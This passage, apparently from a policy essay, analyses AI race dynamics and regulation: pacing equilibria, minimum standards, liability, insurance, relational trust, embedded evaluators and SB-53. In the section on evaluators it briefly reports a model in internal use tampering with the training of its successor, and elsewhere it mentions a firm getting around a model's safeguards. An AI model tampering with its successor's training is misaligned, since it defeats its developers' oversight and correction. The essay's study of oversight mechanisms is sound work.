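| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing, but not racing at all times |

The two limits measure what a firm gains from speed. When both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β), and both prefer the race if that gain is more than the risk. A firm that speeds up while its rival's speed stays the same gains more, (1 − g)α. If the risk is between the limits, both firms would be better off pacing, but each would still race against a rival that never slowed down. If the risk is above the upper limit, a firm in the lead would slow down for a while even against such a rival.

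In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples between the limits, two evenly matched firms earn about 16% more by pacing than by racing. Neither firm can get this gain by slowing down alone. The threat that any departure will start a permanent race can keep both pacing, as in the repeated version of the two developers' dilemma. Pacing is easier to sustain if safety advances faster, the risk is higher or the firms are more patient. It also has to begin before safety has fallen too far behind, because a leader that is far ahead of safety would lose too much by waiting for it to catch up.

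In Fudenberg and Koh's race, firms can respond to each other, and one that falls behind still earns money and can catch up. Tan's game ends with the first deployment. A series of commercial AI models is more like Fudenberg and Koh's race, while a single system that settled the contest for good would be more like Tan's game. It also matters whether a firm that stops can start again, which it cannot do in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh.

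In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, safety improves without investment, so firms have no safety investment to check and watch only each other's capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm hide its newest models for a fixed time before deployment. A firm can use this lag to build a lead before its rival reacts, so between the limits, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. With the values in the table, their formula gives a maximum lag about seven times as long at a risk of 0.9 as at 0.6.

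This is encouraging for agreements about speed, including the slowdown that several heads of AI companies supported in September 2026, because capabilities are easier to observe than safety work. It is less encouraging for agreements about safety spending, because if how fast safety improved depended on what each firm secretly spent, each could leave the spending to the other while appearing to keep pace.

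### Minimum standards and compulsory delays

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) compares rules that a regulator could use to slow a race. Qi describes the paper as preliminary and incomplete. In its model, the quality of an AI system, which includes its safety, rises with development time, quickly at first and then more slowly. In Qi's numerical example, the first firm to release takes 70% of the market.

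| Case | Release date | Quality, as a share of the maximum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A firm with no rival | 2.40 | 91% |
| First of two rivals | 0.38 | 32% |
| First of two rivals, with a tax equal to the harm | 0.78 | 54% |
| Best for society | 2.64 | 93% |

A firm with no rival releases almost as late as would be best for society, even though it ignores the harm to others. Nearly all of the haste in this example comes from rivalry, so a tax on harm corrects only part of it. With a third firm, the first release comes even earlier. If the first to release still takes 70% and the other two share the rest, it comes at about 0.17, with a quality of 16%.

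A minimum standard can solve the problem. If the regulator forbids any release below 93% quality, both firms release at 2.64, because they can't release earlier and gain nothing by waiting longer. But the regulator must be able to measure quality, and Qi notes that the EU has struggled to write technical standards for its AI Act.

Qi claims that a compulsory delay before release would backfire. A firm would have to declare its model finished, then wait to release it without making further changes. Qi argues that firms would declare earlier by exactly the length of the delay, so models would come out on the same date as before but less developed. With a delay of 0.19, quality would fall from 32% to 17%.

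This does not follow from Qi's formula for profits. A delay that applies to every firm shrinks the profits from leading and from following in the same proportion, so it doesn't change the choice between them. The first firm would still declare at 0.38 and release a model of the same quality, only later. The argument would hold if something outside the rule fixed the launch date. For example, a firm that had to match the launch date of a competitor in a country without the rule would need to freeze its model sooner.

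Qi accepts that a delay raises quality if firms can keep working on their models during it. Such a delay could do a lot of good in the running example, because if both developers have to wait anyway, running the programme no longer costs either of them 50 in lost business. Two developers with a λ of 0.3 would then pay for the programme without anyone checking that they had. Developers with a λ below 0.21 would wait and do nothing.

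Voluntary promises to wait can also work in Qi's model, but only if others can detect and punish broken promises. Qi points to Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped its commitment to pause when safety measures lagged behind capabilities. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that holding back alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on.

In this model, rivals can't hide a lack of safety investment. Quality depends only on development time, so anyone who knows when a firm started work can calculate how safe its AI system is. A real developer could spend the same months making its system more capable but no safer.

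### Companies that build on the model

Many AI models reach the public through other companies, which adapt them for a particular use. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) ask which of the companies a safety rule should cover. In the simplest version of their model, a provider sets an initial level of safety, and a business customer sees that level and can add to it. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it contributes. Revenue equals the final level of safety, and the two companies split that revenue in proportions they agreed on at the start.

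If they share it equally, each contributes 0.25 without any regulation, and the final product has a safety of 0.50. Now suppose a regulator requires the customer's product to reach 0.49, slightly below that level. The provider then contributes nothing, because the customer must reach 0.49 whatever level it starts from. The customer contributes the full 0.49, its profit falls from about 0.19 to 0.005, and the product is less safe than it was without the requirement.

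A weaker rule can do more damage. By the same formulas, a requirement of 0.38 would cut final safety by about a quarter. A requirement below 0.375 would have no effect, because the provider would earn more by contributing as before. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the model, there is always a requirement below the unregulated level that backfires, as long as both companies get part of the revenue. In a 2026 article for Fast Company Middle East, Laufer gives the example of a company that builds a clinical notes application and has to do more because the model's developer does less.

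Rules that cover both companies can work much better. If the provider has to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the final product has to reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25. Without the rules, each company does less safety work because it pays the full cost of its own work but gets only half of the revenue. Each is willing to do more if the other has to as well, like the two developers in the prisoner's dilemma.

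These results assume that the customer can see how safe the provider's model is before starting its own work, and that the regulator enforces the requirements perfectly. A customer that couldn't see how safe the model was might discover the provider's neglect only when its own product failed the test.

Unlike Laufer and colleagues, Tsoy does not find that weak rules backfire, and attributes the difference to their simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The order of events probably also matters. In Tsoy's model, the provider does its safety work first and then negotiates fees with several competing firms. When those firms must meet a safety rule, a safer model saves them work, so the provider can charge more for it. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the provider agrees its share of the revenue before doing its safety work.

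Tsoy's provider may still invest too little. For example, an improvement might cost the provider 60 and save each of ten firms 10, leaving the industry 40 better off. If the provider can capture only half of the savings through its fees, it would collect 50, so it doesn't make the improvement. The firms would be willing to cover the difference together, but each negotiates separately and won't pay for what the others gain.

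If the provider charges flat fees and captures half of the gains, and the benefit of its safety data grows with the square root of the amount collected, Tsoy's formulas imply that it collects only about a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The final products need not be less safe, because firms that do some safety work of their own make up the difference. But the industry then pays several times for work that the provider could have done once. Competition between the firms also pushes safety spending up, and Tsoy finds that they generally spend more than would maximise the industry's profit.

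Business customers can therefore make up for a low λ. Suppose that in the running example they bear 40% of the harm from a flaw, and their fees give the developer half of whatever a safer model saves them. This adds 0.2 to the developer's λ. A developer that bears only a tenth of the harm directly then behaves as if its λ were 0.3, which is enough to fund the pilot if it has no rival but not if delay costs it 50. But Tsoy assumes that customers know how much the provider has invested before they negotiate. If they couldn't tell real safety work from imitation, they would pay the same fee for either, and the developer's λ would fall back to 0.1.

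## What can stand in for verification

A gatekeeper can't enforce a rule about safety work that it can't verify, but it can base a rule on something else, such as the damage a model causes. A developer may also have reasons to do the work that don't depend on a rule. In each case somebody still has to observe something, though not always the work itself.

### Liability for harm

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the damage its model causes, however careful the developer was. A court only has to establish that the harm happened and that the model caused it, so it needs no evidence about the safety work.

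In the running example, if imitation always passes the gate, real work after a successful pilot is worth funding only when λ, the share of the harm the developer bears, is at least one sixth. Strict liability would raise λ to 1 if the developer could pay for all the harm. But a developer with assets of 600 can pay only a tenth of a 6,000 harm. Its effective λ is therefore 0.1, which is below one sixth, so it imitates.

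The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. A firm that can't pay for all the harm it might do behaves as if the harm were no larger than its assets. Shavell showed that such firms take too little care and are too willing to take up risky activities. For the developer with assets of 600, the real programme avoids expected payments of 48 (8% of 600), and it would avoid the same 48 if a flaw did ten times as much damage. The developer would need assets of 1,000 for the real programme to be worth its cost.

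The largest developers have far more than that. Gyges (2026) calls Anthropic a trillion-dollar business in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. If courts could seize all that value, the company would bear at least a sixth of any damage up to six trillion dollars. The judgment-proof problem therefore applies mostly to small developers and to catastrophes much larger than the one in the running example. A disaster could also wipe out much of a company's value before the victims collected anything.

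A developer's ability to pay for harm doesn't help if nobody can connect the harm to its model. If investigators can trace only one cyberattack in ten to the AI system that assisted it, a developer that pays in full for each traced attack still has an effective λ of 0.1.

Under a fault rule, the developer pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a rule of this kind to apply to AI companies even if they complied with AI legislation (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

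A fault rule again requires someone to verify the work, but only after an accident, when a court can demand documents and question engineers under oath. If the court can then tell real work from imitation, a developer that did the work pays nothing, and assets of 800 are enough to deter imitation. If the imitation also convinces the court, the developer pays nothing either way and has no reason to do the work. Amodei and Mowshowitz agree that liability should stay but can't ensure safety by itself.

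### Insurance

One remedy for the judgment-proof problem is to make developers insure against the whole harm. Suppose the developer with assets of 600 must buy cover for 6,000, at a premium equal to the expected damage. An insurer that can recognise real safety work charges 120 if the developer carries out the full programme and 600 if it only imitates it. The developer then makes 780 by doing the work and 380 by imitating it.

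An insurer that can't tell real work from imitation has to charge the same premium for both. The developer now saves 80 by imitating and bears none of the damage, so its incentive to do the real work is weaker than without insurance, a problem economists call moral hazard. A deductible of 1,000 would restore the incentive, but this developer couldn't pay it.

Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers can reduce harm despite moral hazard only where something already leads firms to take the wrong amount of care. A firm may be unable to pay for the harm it causes, expect a government bailout, or have founders who are too optimistic. Insurance helps less with small risks and with accidents that hurt a firm's own customers, because customers already punish unsafe products. Trout expects it to help most with catastrophes that hurt people other than the firm's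 customers.

Whether insurers succeed depends on how well they control their clients. They can charge risky clients more, inspect them, refuse cover or decline to pay after gross negligence. Some have enforced private safety codes and paid for safety research, but others have underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged clients to comply superficially and hide information. Trout notes that insurers can more easily measure how much of a risky activity a client does than how carefully the client does it. An AI developer's insurer could therefore base premiums on the number of users more easily than on the quality of the safety programme.

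Trout concludes that insurance could make frontier AI considerably safer, but not if governments leave it to the market. The running example shows one reason. An uninsured developer with assets of 600 makes 940 by releasing without any safety work, so it would not buy a policy that left it with 780. Trout proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophes only, from a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers it insures. The rule would bar developers from insuring themselves through subsidiaries.

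A single insurer wouldn't need to cut prices or relax its inspections to win clients. In a mutual, each developer would also help pay for the others' accidents, so it would have a reason to want strict inspections. But rivals might resist showing their research to each other's staff, and the insurer would still have to price a kind of disaster that has never happened. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research.

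Trout finds that insurance works best when liability doesn't depend on fault, or falls on one party alone. Amodei's fault rule would therefore fit badly with insurance, because an insurer would have to predict what a court would consider careless as well as how often models fail.

### Trust that a developer can lose

Developers deal repeatedly with the same customers, regulators and job applicants. A relational contract is an agreement that people keep because they value their future dealings, not because a court would enforce it. George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin J. Murphy developed the theory in papers including ones from 1994 and 2002, and Jonathan Levin generalised it in 2003. Each side must eventually be able to see whether the other kept its word, but neither has to prove it. The agreement lasts as long as neither side can gain more by breaking it once than it would lose in future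 dealings.

A developer with a λ of 0.1 gains 32 from undetected imitation. If there is a 10% chance that someone later exposes the imitation, the developer must stand to lose trust worth at least 320 to be deterred. This loss can be spread over many releases. If each release counts for 90% as much as the one before, losing trust worth 36 on every future release is enough.

Exposure might come from a former employee or a leaked message. If only an accident can reveal the imitation, trust has to be worth more to deter it. If customers cannot tell whether an accident followed imitation or real work, they would have to withdraw their trust after any accident. Imitation adds only eight percentage points to the risk of an accident, so the trust would have to be worth 400. Honest developers would lose it after one release in fifty. Levin found a similar waste in relationships where only one side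 can judge the work, because that side must sometimes end the relationship after a bad result even though nobody cheated.

A developer's own staff are best placed to see what it does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many of Anthropic's recruits chose the company for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but suspects that some applicants praise the practice because they want the job. Recruits also choose on reputation, before they can see the work. Staff can put pressure on a developer to be honest later, if those who find that the work is an imitation are willing to leave and free to explain why.

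Official checks can weaken this kind of pressure. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994) showed that a fairly good formal contract can make an informal one impossible, because someone who breaks their word can fall back on the formal one. Suppose an official audit let a disgraced developer win back some customers, cutting its potential loss from 320 to 200. The developer would then imitate, unless the audit was good at catching imitation.

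### Who should look for the harm

A regulator could investigate a product's harm without checking whether the developer has done so. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2025), in *Regulation and Responsible Innovation*, model a firm that divides its resources between developing a product and investigating the harm it might do. More investigation makes the firm more likely to discover the harm but less likely to finish the product. The regulator can act only after the product reaches the market. It can investigate at a cost and fine the firm once it knows the harm. Depending on the rules, it can also ban a product whose harm is still unknown.

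The rules that produce the best decisions after launch leave the firm with no reason to investigate beforehand. If the expected harm is modest, the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, so finding harm would only get the firm fined. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans products whose harm is unknown. The firm could avoid the ban by revealing the harm, but the fine would then take all of its profit.

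To see how a smaller fine changes this, suppose a product would earn 100. The firm's chance of finishing it equals the share of resources it puts into development, and its chance of discovering the harm equals the share it puts into investigation. The regulator bans the product if its harm is unknown, and otherwise allows it and charges a fine. With a fine of 100, the firm earns nothing however it divides its resources. With a fine of 60, it does best to split them evenly. It then has a one-in-four chance of both finishing the product and discovering the harm, which would leave it with 40 after the fine, so it earns 10 on average.

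For products that regulators find hard to understand, Figueroa and colleagues therefore recommend departing in two ways from what would be best after launch. The regulator should ban a product if its harm is still unknown after a limited investigation, and it should be lenient with a firm that reports harm. This amounts to a release gate with a reward for honesty. But the ban can lose a lot of value. In the running example, it would block unprotected releases worth 400 to everyone combined.

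Investigation by the regulator is the better choice when it is cheap, but investigating frontier AI is not cheap. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models that developers choose to submit, has a budget of $15 million (Sexton, 2026, *Check Before Launch*). That would pay for only one of the $10 million pilots in the running example.

Two of the model's assumptions fit AI poorly. The first is that the product is hard to modify once its harm is known, as with asbestos or lead paint, whereas a developer can often retrain an AI system. The second is that whatever the firm discovers becomes public. A developer that can withhold its findings will publish the reassuring ones, so leniency towards those who report harm may attract few reports unless the regulator treats silence as a bad sign.

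### Evaluators inside the laboratory

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the five principles for American legislation that Amodei set out in an essay published on 30 November 2026. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release or a training run. Outside evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees at every frontier company. The other two principles would limit how far AI can improve itself without human involvement and how fast the whole industry advances.

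Evaluators with that access would need to catch only about 31% of imitations if failing the gate means a delay followed by the real work. If they can only publish what they find, the penalty has to come from damage to the developer's reputation. In that case, trust worth 64 is enough if evaluators catch half of all imitations, compared with 320 if they catch 10%.

Gyges argued in September that METR, the nonprofit to which Anthropic has given inside access, can't do this job. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors work for the government and have legal authority.

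METR has published criticisms of Anthropic, which is evidence against the idea that friendship has silenced it. The objection about authority is harder to answer while the arrangement is voluntary. A law guaranteeing evaluators access, as Amodei now proposes, would answer that objection, but it would not increase the number of evaluators or make them more independent.

It also wouldn't settle who pays them. Anthropic has said that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. Its other evaluators include the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with developers. Anthropic accepts that there are no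 standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled system for funding them.

More fundamentally, evaluators may have nothing definite to verify. Cotra points out that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that someone could clearly confirm or refute. At Anthropic, METR found that much of the evidence the company later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were quite uncertain about it. An evaluator inside a laboratory can confirm that a team ran a programme properly, but even with full access may have to rely on judgment to decide whether it made the model safe enough.

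Embedded evaluators can still look for dangers that arise before there is a finished model to test. For example, Apollo Research describes a model that the company is using internally tampering with the training of its successor. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the point about timing is sound.

### A compulsory wait

Amodei's proposed limit on self-improvement could be a waiting period. A developer that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) gives the length as 60 to 90 days.

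A regulator could enforce a waiting period without judging anyone's safety work. It would need to know when training ended and whether anyone had used the model for research since then, and both leave dated records. The company holds those records, so enforcement depends on evaluators or inspectors who have access to them. Someone must also decide which models count as "much more capable". A developer could avoid the wait by training a series of models, each only slightly better than the last.

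The wait, like a compulsory delay before release, gives a developer time to examine a model but doesn't require it to use that time. Any examination would at least happen before the model influences its successors.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape regulation to suit themselves. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that the rules impose fixed costs that big laboratories can absorb but the makers of small custom models can't. A compliance cost of 5 would be 0.5% of the value of the release in the running example, but about 6% of the value of a release worth 80. Amodei's rules would spare most small developers because they would apply only to frontier models. But safety advocates have long warned about smaller models that anyone can download and modify, and extending the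 rules to those models would make Sacks's objection much stronger.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to the source of the proposals. Responding to Amodei's first essay on the subject, in September, Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. But Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf doubted that the industry should police itself. In the November essay, Amodei also rejects self-regulation as a complete solution, because a single company that defects could endanger the public.

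### Promises that a company can revise

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The promise was part of a policy that the company had written and could rewrite, so nobody could hold Anthropic to the earlier version.

In the running example, a developer with a λ of 0.1 that has publicly promised to run the full programme gains 52 by openly withdrawing the promise and skipping the work. Everyone sees the withdrawal, so the developer is deterred if it would lose trust worth more than 52. Secretly imitating the programme gains it only 32, but because the chance of exposure is 10%, the trust at stake must be worth 320 to deter it. If that trust is worth between 52 and 320, the developer will leave the promise in place and secretly imitate the programme.

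A developer willing to deceive would withdraw openly only if the trust at stake was worth less than about 22. Above that, it would gain more by pretending to keep its promise. So an open withdrawal like Anthropic's suggests that the company either expected to lose little trust or was unwilling to pretend. Outsiders can't tell which, but they do know that the promise no longer holds. OpenAI, by contrast, never withdrew its pledge of 20% of its computing power, but had worded it too vaguely for anyone to prove a breach.

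Anthropic has also held back without a binding promise. According to Stanton, it postponed training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and said no incident had prompted the delay. It now also waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research to improve future models, at most a quarter of the wait that Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone. The gap fits the reason Anthropic gave in February, that holding back alone achieves little if rivals carry on.

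A company that wanted outsiders to rely on its promises could make them harder to revise. It could promise a year's notice before weakening its policy, or leave a deposit with a third party and forfeit it if it weakened the policy. A court can verify the wording of a published policy, so a contract can depend on it. Such a contract would not, however, stop other companies from copying the promise.

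### What the law already requires

California's SB-53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. The law doesn't require them to use an outside auditor.

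The law does make promises harder to drop quietly, because a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that lies about its safety work can break the law even if the work was voluntary. But the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. In the running example, the developer gains $32 million from imitation, so a single fine would not deter it even if the state caught every case.

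The law's protection for whistleblowers may do more. If it raised the chance that someone exposes imitation from 10% to 20%, the trust needed to deter imitation would fall from 320 to 160.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce the most serious risks, and report serious incidents. Developers must also keep technical documents that the European Commission can ask to see, and the Commission can evaluate models itself. European regulators can therefore find out more than the public can, but the Act does not generally require an independent audit before release.

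No American federal law requires safety testing before a release. In September 2026 the leading laboratories signed what VandeHei and Allen describe as a voluntary accord at the White House, and by early December no new legislation had followed Amodei's first essay. The government can still stop a release. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5 after another company found a way around the model's safeguards. Sexton reports that officials later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had made the model safe. A developer can't work towards a standard that the government never states, so this kind of intervention gives it little reason to invest in any particular safety work.

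A bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would have the government license private auditors to check developers' safety claims. An auditor that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to report it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model. The developers would pay the auditors, which Sexton warns could lead them to approve claims without real scrutiny. The bill also doesn't require anyone to decide before a model's release whether to block it.
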